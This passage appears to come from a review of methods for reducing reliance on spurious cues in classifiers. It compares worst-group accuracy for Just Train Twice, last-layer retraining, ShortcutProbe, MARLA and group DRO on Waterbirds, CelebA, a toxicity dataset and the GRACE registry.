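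Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA in all three papers. Its gain on Waterbirds was only 2 to 3 points in two of them. Zheng and colleagues report a larger gain, but their 86.7% matches the figure Liu and colleagues got by tuning with group labels, and is far above the 62.5% Liu and colleagues got without those labels. Zheng and colleagues' result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

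Last-layer retraining seems to keep nearly all of its benefit on Waterbirds, but the dataset helps. *Nuisances via Negativa* notes that bird type is unrelated to background in the Waterbirds validation set. Balancing the two classes there produces data without the spurious correlation, even without background labels. Tuning on this set also penalises a network that relies on the background, because half of the waterbirds in the set are on land.

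Experiments with ShortcutProbe support this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues used data from the Waterbirds training set instead of the validation set, the method hardly improved on ordinary training. They attribute this to the network already getting most of its training examples right, which would also make its errors less informative.

CelebA is a harder test because men make up only about one in fifteen of the blond portraits, even after blond and dark hair are balanced. Last-layer retraining reached 72% to 74% without group labels and 88.3% with them.

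If group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 88.9% is roughly what is achievable on CelebA, the margin-controlling losses closed 41% to 61% of the gap left by ordinary training, and MARLA closed about 80%. These methods had no information about gender, so much of CelebA's worst-group failure looks like a fault of training. Fixing the rest may require cue labels or a method that nobody has tried.

It is less clear why the newer methods work. On a chest X-ray dataset, ShortcutProbe still helped when its directions were random instead of learned, so its success is weak evidence that it had found the real shortcuts. Restricting MARLA's correction to a few directions seems to help, since a version that could adjust the whole last layer scored 82.0% on Waterbirds instead of 90.1%. Neither method changes the earlier layers, so neither can recover a feature the network never learned.

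### Knowing only some of the groups

Developers may know about one cue but not another. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that for any division of the data into groups, at least one group is risky to leave out of group DRO. When that group is omitted, either ordinary training already gives one of the best solutions for the remaining groups, or at least one of those best solutions has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does. This is consistent with the UrbanCars finding that correcting for one cue can worsen failures on another.

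Partial knowledge often helped in the researchers' experiments, and the theorem does not imply that every omission does harm. On a dataset of online comments, models had to detect toxicity without relying on mentions of particular identities. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.0% across all the identities. Group DRO raised this to between 62.9% and 66.7% when the researchers revealed only one identity, such as "Muslim" or "Black".

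Remedies can also do harm where there is little to fix. Ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.3% on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart conditions. When run without group labels, Just Train Twice lowered it to 67.2% and automatic feature reweighting to 52.7%. MARLA scored 94.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between its runs.
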